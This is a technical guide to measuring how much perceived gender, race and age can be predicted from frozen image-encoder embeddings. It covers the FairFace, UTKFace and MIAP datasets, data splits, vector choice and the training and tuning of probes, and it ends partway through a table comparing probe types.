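# Measuring how much gender, race and age can be read from frozen image embeddings

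## What is measured and why

A pretrained vision model is a neural network that has learned from a large collection of images, often hundreds of millions, before being put to a particular use. Its core is an image encoder, which converts the pixels of a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding, usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers long. An embedding's position relative to other embeddings is what matters, because the individual numbers have no agreed meaning. For example, two photographs of dogs on beaches tend to have embeddings that are close together and far from that of a scanned tax form.

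The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report collecting 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, then training an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs. It compares every image with every caption by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, then adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine for true pairs and lower it for false ones. The model is given no separate labels for what a picture contains and is trained only to produce embeddings that match each image to its caption among the 32,768 in the batch. Other encoders, such as DINOv2, learn from images alone.

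Computing an embedding takes much more computation than using one, so organisations compute it once and keep it. A photo search engine stores one embedding per image and answers a query by finding the nearest ones. With CLIP, the query can be a sentence. Fraud teams use similar methods to spot reused portraits and doctored identity documents. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Measurement to Mitigation* that many of these firms choose general-purpose encoders because privacy law or internal policy keeps them from using face recognition. Medical researchers increasingly share embeddings instead of scans. According to He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, this saves storage, transmission and computing, and the recipients train their own small models on the embeddings. Multimodal models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them, also take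 an image encoder's output as input.

One encoder can end up in many products that its makers never had in mind. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, give this as a reason to examine the encoder itself. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) recovers tags and descriptions from embeddings alone, and on that basis disputes the common assumption that embeddings are harmless because nobody can look at one and see a face.

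### The terms

Gender, race and age are sensitive attributes, meaning personal characteristics on which the law often restricts unequal treatment. Gender here means perceived gender, which an annotator assigned from a picture and which may differ from the person's identity. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) note in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* that most image datasets hold no self-reported identities. Researchers therefore work with what annotators thought they saw. The age labels in FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP, three public datasets that suit this measurement, also describe appearance, as do the race labels in the first two. MIAP has no race labels.

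A frozen encoder is a pretrained vision model whose weights stay unchanged during the measurement. A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that learns to predict an attribute from the embeddings. The encoder is frozen because the goal is to measure what its embeddings already contain. If it were trained along with the probe, a good result would show what the encoder can learn about gender instead.

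Leakage is the extent to which a probe can predict a sensitive attribute from embeddings better than from class frequencies alone. Class frequencies are the baseline because, in a dataset where 70% of the people are men, always guessing "man" is right 70% of the time without using the images. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had earlier defined leakage as the success rate of an "attacker" trained to guess gender from a model's outputs. They regarded this rate as a lower bound because a better attacker might exist. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of face-recognition embeddings, likewise notes that accuracy above chance proves some information is present, but accuracy at chance proves almost nothing, since a stronger probe might still find information that a weak one missed.

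### One photograph, from pixels to score

Suppose an annotator has labelled a photograph of a person behind a market stall "female". Software resizes the photograph to, say, 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 numbers at three colour values per pixel. The frozen encoder turns these into an embedding of perhaps 768 numbers. The rest of the measurement doesn't use the picture.

A linear probe has 768 weights and one constant for each class. To get a class's raw score, it multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching weight, then adds up the products and the constant. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. If the raw scores are 1.4 for "female" and −0.8 for "male", the probabilities are about 0.90 and 0.10.

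The penalty for each image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the recorded label. Here that probability was 0.90, so the penalty is about 0.11. If the annotator had written "male", which the probe gave 0.10, the penalty would have been about 2.30. Log-loss is the average penalty over all the test images, and a lower value means more leakage. Always assigning 0.50 to each of two equally common classes gives a loss of about 0.69, called the reference loss. A probe with a loss near 0.69 does little better than that, while a loss near zero means it predicts nearly all the labels correctly and with high confidence. The loss for race and age is calculated the same way, but with more classes. FairFace, for example, has seven race categories, so its race probe outputs seven probabilities.

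The probe is trained on embeddings of other labelled photographs from the same encoder. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) describes much the same procedure as an attack, so a probe tests something an outsider could do. An adversary collects photographs with known attributes, submits them to the encoder, trains a classifier on the resulting embeddings, and applies it to the embedding of a picture the adversary has never seen. The adversary needs only the encoder's outputs, not its weights, and the collected photographs need not come from the same source as the target. In the setting that He and colleagues study, the adversary needs even less, because a hospital that received shared embeddings could train on its own patients' records and then infer the same attribute for all the other patients.

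### Why the information is there at all

CLIP was not trained to predict gender or race, but an encoder has to keep whatever helps it distinguish images. That includes hair, clothing, skin tone and wrinkles, which also correlate with gender, race or age. A probe can succeed if some weighted sum of the embedding's 768 numbers tends to be higher for one group than for another, even if no single number represents gender.

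Song and Shmatikov's experiments suggest that a model can pick up a sensitive attribute even when the attribute is not a useful shortcut for its assigned task. They trained a small network to classify faces by gender and could then recover race from its internal representation, although gender and race were almost unrelated in the training data. This worked even when every face in the training data belonged to a single race. They call this overlearning and attribute it to the general-purpose features that networks develop in their early layers even when trained for simple goals.

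Some of the cues that help predict gender are not on the person. Meister and colleagues use the term "gender artifacts" for any visual cue that correlates with gender labels in a dataset, and they found such cues in pose, in the person's position within the frame and in the background. Even the average colour of a picture predicts the label somewhat better than chance, likely because many pictures of men in the datasets show grassy sports fields, while many of women are close-ups. Wang and colleagues make a related point about cooking. If children appear more often in pictures of women and are not labelled, then including equal numbers of men and women cooking will not break the link between gender and the scene. A probe that predicts gender correctly may therefore be relying on the surroundings, such as grass, rather than on the person.

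Captions give models such as CLIP a more direct way to learn gender, race and age. The web data that Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) used for training in *CLIP the Bias* includes captions like "photo of man surfing during daytime". If the same batch also contains an image of a woman surfing and its caption, an encoder that distinguishes men from women will match images to captions more reliably, which training rewards. Words like "boy" and "grandmother" similarly encourage the encoder to distinguish ages. Cues to race are not rare either. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) searched the captions of that open web collection for countries and other terms associated with seven racial or ethnic groups, and sampled a million images for each group.

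The *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that caption writers mention gender more often when someone's role departs from the traditional one, and that they sometimes write "man" for a woman in stereotypically male surroundings. The captions an encoder learns from therefore reflect assumptions about which settings go with which gender.

### Two opposite readings of the same number

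A privacy auditor would consider it a defect if a probe could read perceived gender from an encoder's embeddings almost without error. He et al. invoke the principle of least privilege, under which shared embeddings should support the task the recipient is authorised to do and as little else as possible. In their medical example, the task is detecting a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and the recipient should not learn whether the patient has a chest tube. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to sex, which a classifier can predict from the embeddings of brain scans.

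Someone auditing for discrimination also wants embeddings that carry no trace of gender, because a hiring or lending classifier built on them alone could not give men and women different patterns of results. *FairNVT* (2026), a paper on fairer image classification, therefore treats low probe accuracy on frozen embeddings as a sign of fairness.

A team checking whether another system treats groups equally needs to know who in the test pictures belongs to which group. Labelling errors spoil the audit, especially for underrepresented groups. In *Patch n' Pack*, Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) train linear probes on frozen features to provide such labels, and they present higher accuracy as an improvement. *FairNVT* also uses one of their datasets, the celebrity portraits of CelebA, but rates a model as fairer when the classifier fails to identify the group. Girrbach and colleagues needed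 accurate labels for nearly 200 million detected people, too many to label by hand, but they fine-tuned their labelling model instead of using a frozen encoder.

Removing gender information could also make a model less useful. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues observe that the simplest way to rid a model of gender bias would be to make it unable to recognise gender, but they reject this for CLIP-style models because such a model might no longer tell "father" from "mother" in a caption. After rebalancing their training data to reduce bias, they confirmed that the model could still recognise men and women, and counted this as a strength of the method.

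In *Women also Snowboard*, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) want a captioning model to be confident about gender when the person's appearance gives evidence of it and evenly split when something hides that evidence. This seems the most sensible standard for captions, but a single average over a test set cannot show whether a model meets it, because the same low log-loss could come from using people's appearance or from guessing by their sports equipment.

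Some researchers prefer not to train such probes. Goyal and colleagues cite ethical concerns about predicting gender and instead check whether the images nearest to a given person in embedding space show people of the same group. This test still depends on gender labels that someone has supplied. Radford and colleagues do fit classifiers for race, gender and age on CLIP's features, but say they do not mean to endorse such classification in deployed systems.

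The score alone does not show whether higher or lower is better. Meister and colleagues make this point about their own accuracy measure, which they refuse to treat as a fairness metric, and it applies equally to log-loss. Whether a low value is welcome depends on who holds the embeddings, what they are allowed to do with them, and whether the task needs the attribute. An arrow in a results table that marks higher or lower probe scores as better therefore reflects the purpose of whoever made the table.

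The measurement uses a dataset of people with labels for gender, race or age, part of which is set aside for testing. The frozen encoder processes every image once, and the embeddings are stored. One probe per attribute is trained on the training part, and its log-loss on the test part is compared with the reference loss. The race and age scores are then computed again separately for people perceived as women and people perceived as men, because the overall average can hide a gap between them.

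## The three datasets and how to prepare them

FairFace and UTKFace contain pictures of single faces, labeled for gender, race and age. MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People) contains everyday photographs, often of several people. It is labeled only for gender and age, so a race probe needs FairFace or UTKFace. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used all three datasets when testing whether CLIP-style models link occupations to one gender. They included MIAP because cultural bias also involves objects and social practices, which pictures of faces mostly leave out.

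### FairFace

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021) built FairFace so that White faces would not dominate it. Most of its 108,501 images come from YFCC-100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs, and some from Twitter and online newspapers. They first labelled 7,125 randomly drawn faces to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photographs. They then adjusted how many images they took from each country, and stopped sampling the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. They excluded faces smaller than 50 by 50 pixels.

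Kärkkäinen and Joo based the seven race categories on those of the US Census Bureau. They counted Latino as a race, though it is often treated as an ethnicity, because they thought people could judge it from a face. They judged that Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people look distinct, so they gave each group its own category. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples.

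Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of each face in FairFace. Kärkkäinen and Joo kept a label if at least two workers agreed. If all three differed, they sent the image to three new workers and discarded it if those workers could not agree either. They then trained a model on the labels, ran it over the whole dataset, and rechecked by hand the images where its prediction differed from the label. The model therefore influenced the labels only by selecting which ones a person rechecked. Discarding disputed faces probably makes the remaining ones somewhat easier for a probe to classify.

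The public release of FairFace is smaller than the dataset in the paper. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for FairFace* lists 86,744 training images and 10,954 validation images, or 97,698 in all. There is no test set. The release has a true-or-false column named "service_test", but the card's contributors write that they are not sure what it is, so it would be a mistake to use it as a test split.

FairFace is roughly balanced on race and on gender, but not on every combination of the two. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) reports counts of the released images by both attributes. Women make up 47% of the training images but only 31% of the Middle Eastern ones. As a result, Middle Eastern faces make up 14% of the men's images and 7% of the women's, so splitting the race probe's score by gender compares scores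 computed on different mixes of races.

### UTKFace

UTKFace has more than 20,000 images, each showing one face, with ages from 0 to 116. It grew out of work on software that makes faces look older or younger. For *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (2017), Zhang, Song and Qi took about 3,000 images from MORPH and CACD, two existing face datasets with few very young or very old people. They collected another 7,670 from Bing and Google with search terms such as "baby", "teenager" and "15 years old". Kärkkäinen and Joo warn that such searches may return stereotypical faces or favour celebrities.

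The collection in the 2017 paper had 10,670 images, spread evenly over gender and age, and its age categories ended at 80. The released dataset, UTKFace, is about twice as large and includes much older people, so the paper's figures do not describe it. AICIP, the University of Tennessee laboratory that distributes UTKFace, puts the labels in each file name and publishes no official split.

According to AICIP, an algorithm called DEX estimated age, gender and race, and a human annotator checked the estimates. ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI*, the project behind DEX, provides pretrained models for age and gender, so it is unclear what produced the initial race estimates. Having one person check an algorithm's estimates is also a weaker safeguard than having three people label each image independently, because the checker may accept a plausible mistake.

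The class proportions depend on which images a team uses. Krishnan and colleagues trained on 10,143 UTKFace images from four race groups, excluding "Others", and 59% of the faces were male. Zhang and colleagues' earlier collection had equal numbers of men and women. Anyone using UTKFace should count the labels in the file names after filtering instead of quoting a published share.

### MIAP

MIAP adds missing boxes around people in Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs. Originally, an image classifier proposed labels for each picture, annotators confirmed or rejected them, and other annotators drew boxes around the matching objects. If the classifier proposed "woman" but not "man", the men in the picture could end up without a box. For *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled 100,000 images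 containing at least one person and had annotators box everyone in them. This added boxes for previously unboxed people in 30,474 of the images.

For each box, annotators recorded the person's gender presentation as "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". They could choose one of the first two even if they could not see the face. For age they chose "young", "middle", "older" or "unknown", and took the older category when unsure between two. The dataset's data card, *Open Images Extended* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021), describes the annotators as paid workers in India. No classifier supplied the gender or age labels. The dataset has no race or skin tone labels.

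Before releasing MIAP, the team set gender to "unknown" for everyone labelled "young". The data card still lists the unknown share as 39.5%, which matches the count from before that change. The share in the released files is between 39.5% and 46%. It would be 46% if none of the 28,806 "young" boxes had already been "unknown".

Google also states on its *Open Images Extended* page that it does not support building gender or age classifiers from MIAP, and the data card lists such classification as an unsafe use. A probe that predicts gender or age is such a classifier, even if it is used only to audit an encoder. The card does encourage fairness evaluation, so a cautious team could train its gender probe on FairFace and use MIAP only for testing. The score would then be harder to interpret because it would also reflect the difference between face crops and whole scenes.

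### Faces and scenes compared

| | FairFace | UTKFace | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 97,698 released; 108,501 in the paper | More than 20,000 | 100,000, with 454,331 boxes |
| Source | Mostly Flickr | MORPH, CACD and web searches | Open Images, from Flickr |
| Gender labels | Male, female | Male, female | Predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine, unknown |
| Race labels | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Others | None |
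| Age labels | Nine groups: 0–2, 3–9, six ten-year groups from 10–19 up to 60–69, and more than 70 | Whole years, 0 to 116 | Young, middle, older, unknown |
| Who or what labelled | Majority of three online workers, then a model-guided recheck | DEX algorithm, then one annotator | Paid annotators |
| Gender shares | 53% male, 47% female | 59% male, 41% female in the subset of Krishnan and colleagues | 38% masculine, 22% feminine, 40% unknown, before the change for "young" |
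| Race shares | White 19%, Latino 15%, Black 14%, Indian 14%, East Asian 14%, Southeast Asian 12%, Middle Eastern 11% | White 30%, Black 27%, Indian 24%, Asian 20% in the same subset | None |
| Official split | 86,744 training, 10,954 validation | None | 70,000 training, 7,410 validation, 22,590 test |

A person fills much of the picture in a face dataset, but in MIAP they may be a small part of a street or a living room. Among boxes with both attributes known, 40.1% cover more than a tenth of the image, but 17.2% cover less than a hundredth. An encoder with a 224 by 224 pixel input would shrink a person covering one hundredth of the picture to the equivalent of a square 22 pixels wide. The same embedding must also represent the rest of the scene, including any other people.

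A higher log-loss on MIAP than on FairFace is not enough to show that an encoder records less about gender in everyday photographs, because the people in them may just be harder to see. Scenes can also make the task easier, since surroundings and clothing offer cues that a tight face crop excludes.

### Matching one embedding to one person

MIAP labels each person in an image separately, but an embedding represents the whole image. If the image shows a man and a woman, neither person's gender label is right for the embedding.

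A team can keep only images with one person, so that the label and the embedding describe the same person and the surroundings stay in the image. This removes couples, families and crowds, and much of the variety that makes MIAP useful. The filter must use MIAP's boxes, because an image with one box in the original Open Images may contain several people.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead keep images in which only one perceived gender appears. This keeps many group pictures, such as a photograph of four women, but the age label can still be ambiguous, because the women might be a grandmother and her granddaughters. The method also requires a rule for people of unknown gender. Girrbach and colleagues, who derived labels for whole web images from labels for individual people, call an image "male" if it contains men and possibly people of unclear gender, but no women. In MIAP, every young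 person has unknown gender, so the matching rule for women would label a photograph of a mother and her small son "feminine". Excluding every image that contains a person of unknown gender prevents this, but also removes every image that contains someone labelled "young".

Cropping each image to the person's box makes MIAP more like the face datasets and allows every labelled person to be included. However, a box may include part of a neighbour, and a small crop becomes blurred when enlarged to the encoder's input size. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), a study of chatbots that accept images, keeps the highest-resolution crops so that the people are clearly recognisable, but this favours people close to the camera. Setting a minimum size instead excludes fewer people. Girrbach and colleagues set theirs at 30 pixels on the shorter side,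 in images of 256 by 256 pixels, because automatic gender labels matched human labels less than 90% of the time below that size.

Whether to test on whole images or crops depends on how a product uses the encoder. Whole images suit a photo library that stores one embedding per picture, and the labels are clearest when each image shows only one person. If a system detects people first and then embeds each one, crops are the closer match. Running both tests on the same one-person images shows how much the surroundings affect the score, although cropping also enlarges the person, which could affect the score too.

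Whichever images a team keeps, it should remove boxes marked "IsGroupOf" or "IsDepictionOf". The first field marks a single box drawn around a group of five or more people, so an image with one box may show a crowd. The second marks boxes around paintings and figurines of people.

Filtering also changes the proportions of the splits. MIAP's training images average 5.2 boxes each and its test images 3.1, so a one-person filter may well discard a larger share of the training set. The class frequencies in each split then need to be recounted.

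### Unknown and leftover labels

Dropping the boxes whose gender is labelled "unknown" keeps a gender probe's score focused on gender. If "unknown" were a third class, much of the score would come from recognising children and distant figures. Almost half of the boxes with both attributes unknown cover less than a hundredth of the image. Once the unknown-gender boxes are dropped, the result applies to people whose gender an annotator felt able to judge, and it probably overstates leakage for the blurred and half-hidden people in other photographs. A report should state how many boxes were dropped.

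The age probe should drop only boxes whose age is unknown. No "young" person has a gender label, so also dropping boxes with unknown gender would remove that whole class. By the paper's counts, 86% of the boxes with a known age are "middle", 11% are "young" and 3% are "older". Splitting the age score by perceived gender leaves only "middle" and "older", in a ratio of about 26 to 1, which makes MIAP a poor dataset for comparing age leakage between women and men.

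The race labels in UTKFace include "Others", for which AICIP gives Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people as examples, so the category combines groups that may have little in common visually. Krishnan and colleagues left it out and used the other four classes. This gives the probe better-defined classes, but the score then covers fewer of the people in the dataset. Keeping all five is the better default for measuring leakage, and a four-class score can be added for comparison with published work.

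### Grouping UTKFace ages

A probe that treated every age from 0 to 116 as a separate class would have 117 classes, some with very few examples. Researchers therefore group the ages, but in different ways. *Enhancing Fairness of Visual Attribute Predictors* (2022) uses three groups: under 31, 31 to 60, and over 60. *Age Progression and Regression with Spatial Attention Modules* (2019) uses nine, with narrow groups for childhood, such as 0–3 and 4–11, and a last group from 81 to 116.

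FairFace's nine age groups are the most useful choice if the report will show both face datasets, because UTKFace's single-year ages can be sorted into any grouping but a FairFace group such as "20–29" can't be divided further. FairFace's last two groups are "60–69" and "more than 70", which leaves no place for someone aged exactly 70. The natural reading is to put 70-year-olds in the last group.

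MIAP's annotators labelled people "young", "middle" or "older" by impression rather than by a range of years, so no grouping of UTKFace ages will reproduce MIAP's age categories exactly.

### Splits, duplicates and repeated people

MIAP's official split has separate images for training, tuning and testing. With FairFace, researchers usually test on the validation images and set aside part of the training images for tuning. Krishnan and colleagues did this, using 70% of the training set to fit their models and 30% to check them. For UTKFace, each team has to make its own split. *Age Progression and Regression with Spatial Attention Modules* uses a random 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing. Publishing the list of file names in each part lets others repeat the measurement.

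Splitting the photographs purely at random can put copies of the same photograph, or different photographs of the same person, in both the training and test data. The probe is then tested on embeddings close to ones whose labels it has already learned. This lowers the log-loss and makes the embeddings appear to leak more about gender, race and age than they would for people who aren't in the training data.

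UTKFace is especially likely to contain several images of the same person. MORPH, one of its sources, has 55,000 images of 13,000 people, or about four each. In an earlier version of the *FairFace* paper, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) measured the distances between face embeddings in random samples from several datasets and found more tight clusters of very similar faces in UTKFace than in FairFace. FairFace can also contain repeated people, since a Flickr user may upload many pictures of the same friends.

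In both Krishnan and colleagues' study and the 2019 age-progression paper, all images of a person are on the same side of the split. The labels in UTKFace and FairFace are not enough to do this, because UTKFace's file names give only age, gender, race and time of collection, and FairFace's release has no identity field. A practical method is to compute face-recognition embeddings for all the images, link every pair closer than a chosen distance, and place each linked group entirely in training or entirely in test. Somebody should look at a sample of pairs near the cut-off, because a cut-off that is too loose links strangers who look alike, and one that is too strict misses the same person at different ages.

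All MIAP crops from one photograph must stay on the same side of the train/test split. The official split ensures this because it assigns whole images, but a new random split of the boxes would not.

### FairFace's tight and wide crops

Kärkkäinen and Joo's *FairFace* download page offers the face images in two versions, with padding of 0.25 and 1.25. Padding is the margin that dlib, the software used to make the crops, adds on each side of the face, as a fraction of the unpadded crop's width. The tight version is 1.5 times as wide as the unpadded crop, and the wide version is 3.5 times as wide. Kärkkäinen and Joo used the tight version for their main experiments and the wide version to test commercial face-analysis services.

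The tight crop suits a question about faces and mostly keeps clothing and background from affecting the score. The wide crop includes more of both, as well as more hair, and looks more like the photographs a general-purpose encoder was trained on. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* treats the two crops as separate datasets, which is sensible because averaging their scores would hide the effect of the margin.

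Both versions have the same people, labels and split. If the probe's log-loss falls when only the crop is widened, the improvement comes from the extra margin. A team with time for only one version should choose the wide crop to audit a general-purpose encoder, or the tight crop to compare results with UTKFace's aligned and cropped faces.

### Why different categories give different scores

Suppose an embedding shows fairly clearly that annotators would label a person Asian, but not whether they would choose East or Southeast Asian. With FairFace's categories, a probe might give each of those two labels a probability of 0.45 and split the remaining 0.10 among the other five. The penalty is about 0.80 whichever of the two labels is recorded. With UTKFace's categories, a probe with the same information would give "Asian" a probability of 0.90, for a penalty of about 0.11. The penalty for the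 same photograph and embedding is therefore more than seven times as large with FairFace's categories.

Kärkkäinen and Joo's 2019 results show how merging race categories affects measured accuracy. They trained a classifier on FairFace and tested it on pictures from Twitter, news media and protests. On average, it labelled 88% of Asian faces correctly when East Asian and Southeast Asian counted as one category. When they counted separately, it labelled 76% of East Asian faces and 38% of Southeast Asian faces correctly.

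Merging race categories before scoring removes part of the difference between datasets. Summing the probe's probabilities for East Asian and Southeast Asian gives its probability for "Asian" for each image. To compare FairFace with UTKFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo reduced both to White, Black, Asian and Indian. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of image generators that uses FairFace's classifier, also combines the two Asian groups and uses four race classes. Other groups are harder to match. AICIP places Middle Eastern people under "Others" in UTKFace, but Kärkkäinen and Joo's overview of existing datasets shows them merged with White.

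The photographs differ between datasets even when the categories match. With the same four classes, the FairFace-trained classifier was right for 75% of non-White faces in FairFace and 80% in UTKFace. Subtracting the log-loss from each dataset's reference loss adjusts for the number and frequency of the classes, but not for how hard they are to tell apart. Age has the same problem. A probe that cannot tell a 35-year-old from a 45-year-old is not penalized when one group covers ages 31 to 60, but is penalized under FairFace's ten-year groups.

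## Extracting embeddings and training the probe

After the images are labeled and split, the next step is to run each one through the frozen encoder and keep one vector per image. An encoder computes many vectors while producing its output, and which one is kept can change the result as much as the choice of encoder.

### Choosing the vector

Most recent encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compute a vector for each. A 224 by 224 pixel image in patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 vectors. Many models add another vector, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches. The embedding can be the class token or the average of the patch vectors. Some models have a layer that computes a learned weighted average of the patch vectors. *Getting ViT in Shape* (Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) takes the 1,152-number vector for its probes from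 such a layer.

CLIP-style models then multiply the pooled vector by a matrix that projects it into the space they share with text. In CLIP's ViT-L/14 version, this reduces the vector from 1,024 numbers to 768. Radford and colleagues trained their probes on the vector before this projection, whereas a photo search engine stores the one after it. Any weighted sum of the projected numbers is also a weighted sum of the original ones, so a linear probe without regularisation can fit the training labels at least as well before the projection as after it.

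An audit of a product should use exactly the vector that the product stores, because results can differ between vectors from the same model. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) took a language model that summarises hospital notes and trained it until probes could barely predict a patient's recorded race from the vector at the last word of the input. Probes could still predict race much better from the average of the vectors at all the words. For a general comparison of encoders, each model's own pooled output before any projection is a reasonable default.

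Probes can sometimes read more about race, age and gender from a network's earlier layers than from its output. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) took three older networks trained to recognise objects and trained linear probes on their representations of FairFace images to distinguish all 126 combinations of race, age and gender. The probes did best on the middle layers and poorly on the final one. Probing the middle layers requires access to the model, so stored embeddings alone are not enough.

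### From images to stored vectors

Each encoder needs images at the size and colour scaling used in its training. The model's preprocessing code handles this, but it may also crop. CLIP's standard preprocessing shrinks the shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps the central square, so a 3:2 photograph loses a third of its area. In MIAP, the lost area may include the labelled person, and a tall crop of a standing person can lose the head. Adding plain borders to make the image square avoids both problems, though the person then takes up fewer pixels. The face crops in FairFace and UTKFace are already square.

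The encoder must also be in evaluation mode, which turns off dropout, a training technique that randomly sets values to zero. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) showed how much this can matter by rechecking a study of encoders for brain recordings. The study had reported that a little extra training raised one encoder's AUC for detecting seizures from 0.54 to 0.84. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The study's released code left dropout on and read the probe's input from a layer meant for reconstructing the signal. When Johny and Sankoorikal ran the encoder without extra training, it scored 0.65 with both problems present and 0.92 with both corrected. Extra training then added nothing measurable.

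As a quick check, the same image embedded twice should give the same vector, apart from rounding. At four bytes per number, 768-number embeddings for all 97,698 released FairFace images take about 300 megabytes, which is small enough to keep. Each row should include its file name so that embeddings can be matched to the correct labels, because a probe trained on mismatched labels learns nothing useful.

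### The model and its training objective

Embedding dimensions often differ in scale, so the usual next step is to standardise them by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both statistics should be computed on the training set alone, as in *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), so that no information from the test images enters the fit.

Multinomial logistic regression is the linear probe from the market-stall example, with a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* for each of *K* classes. For a standardised embedding *z*, the softmax gives class *k* the probability

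$$p_k(z) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot z + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot z + b_j)}$$

Training looks for the weights and constants that minimise

$$J(W,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(z_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

where *N* is the number of training images and *y* with subscript *i* is the label of image *i*. The first term is the log-loss on the training images. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. When λ is very large, the weights shrink to almost zero and the constants reproduce the class frequencies, so the probe does no better than the reference loss. When λ is zero and a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, the weights grow without limit and the probe becomes certain of every answer, including its wrong answers on new images.

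The penalty is the reason for standardising. Many systems rescale embeddings to length 1, which leaves 768 numbers with a typical size of about 0.036. The weights must then be about 28 times as large to produce the same raw scores as with standardised embeddings, which makes the penalty 768 times as large. A value of λ that suits standardised embeddings could therefore keep the weights so small that the probe gives almost the same scores for every image.

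For any λ above zero the objective has a single minimum, so two correct programs should give the same predictions, though their settings may look different. The Python library scikit-learn uses an inverse strength, C, and sums the losses instead of averaging them, so λ = 1/(C*N*). With 70,000 images, C = 1 gives a λ of only about 0.000014, and the same C on a smaller dataset is a stronger penalty per image.

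### Choosing the regularisation strength

Training loss is always lowest with the weakest penalty, so λ has to be chosen on validation images not used to fit the probe. One fits a probe for each value in a wide range and keeps the one with the lowest validation log-loss. Radford and colleagues tried 96 values, and *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) describes a search over 45, from a millionth to 100,000, that starts each fit from the previous solution to save time. Selecting by accuracy is also common, but an accurate probe can be badly overconfident, so λ should be chosen by log-loss when that is the final score.

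If the best value is at the end of the range, the search should extend past it. The test images are used only once, after all tuning is finished.

### Comparing encoders fairly

A probe for FairFace's seven race categories has 5,383 weights and constants if the embedding has 768 numbers, and 14,343 if it has 2,048. The wider embedding may contain more information, but it also makes it easier for the probe to fit accidents of the training set. With 768 numbers, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any 769 images into two groups, however they are labeled. Krug and Stober had the same problem with larger probes. One layer would have needed a probe with 101 million weights, and they had at most 128 training images per group. They shrank the layers first, but many of their probes still classified the training images very well and new ones badly.

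The probes for all encoders should therefore be trained on the same images. Repeating the fit with, for example, 1,000 and 10,000 images shows whether the encoders' ranking depends on the amount of data. Another run can use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most, to reduce all the embeddings to the same width. This run should only supplement the full-width results, because the discarded directions may be the ones that reveal gender, and an attacker would have the full vector anyway. A wider vector also doesn't always give a large advantage. In *Getting ViT in Shape*, a linear probe on the 1,152-number vector recognised objects with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for a much larger model with a wider output.

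λ needs a separate search for every encoder, with the same effort each time. Johny and Sankoorikal saw one encoder gain between 1.9 and 9.2 AUC points from extra training when every probe followed a fixed recipe of ten passes through the data. Those gains shrank when they gave all the probes the same search over 30 settings and up to 500 passes. Part of the apparent difference between the encoders had been a difference in how well one recipe suited them.

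### What different probes can detect

A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the embedding's numbers, so it misses patterns such as one group lying at both ends of a direction and the other in the middle.

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier (k-NN) has no weights to train. It finds the *k* training embeddings closest to a new one and predicts from their labels, so it can separate groups that are curved or scattered. However, the distance depends on every dimension. If gender affects only a few directions and pose or lighting affects hundreds, the nearest neighbours will be pictures with similar pose or lighting.

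A small neural network, often called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, can learn to ignore irrelevant directions and to draw curved boundaries. But it needs more data and tuning, and its result varies with the random starting weights.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared all three on embeddings from six medical models. They kept each patient's images on one side of the split and tuned each probe on validation data. Their mean AUCs for predicting race were:

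| Model | Linear probe | k-NN | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
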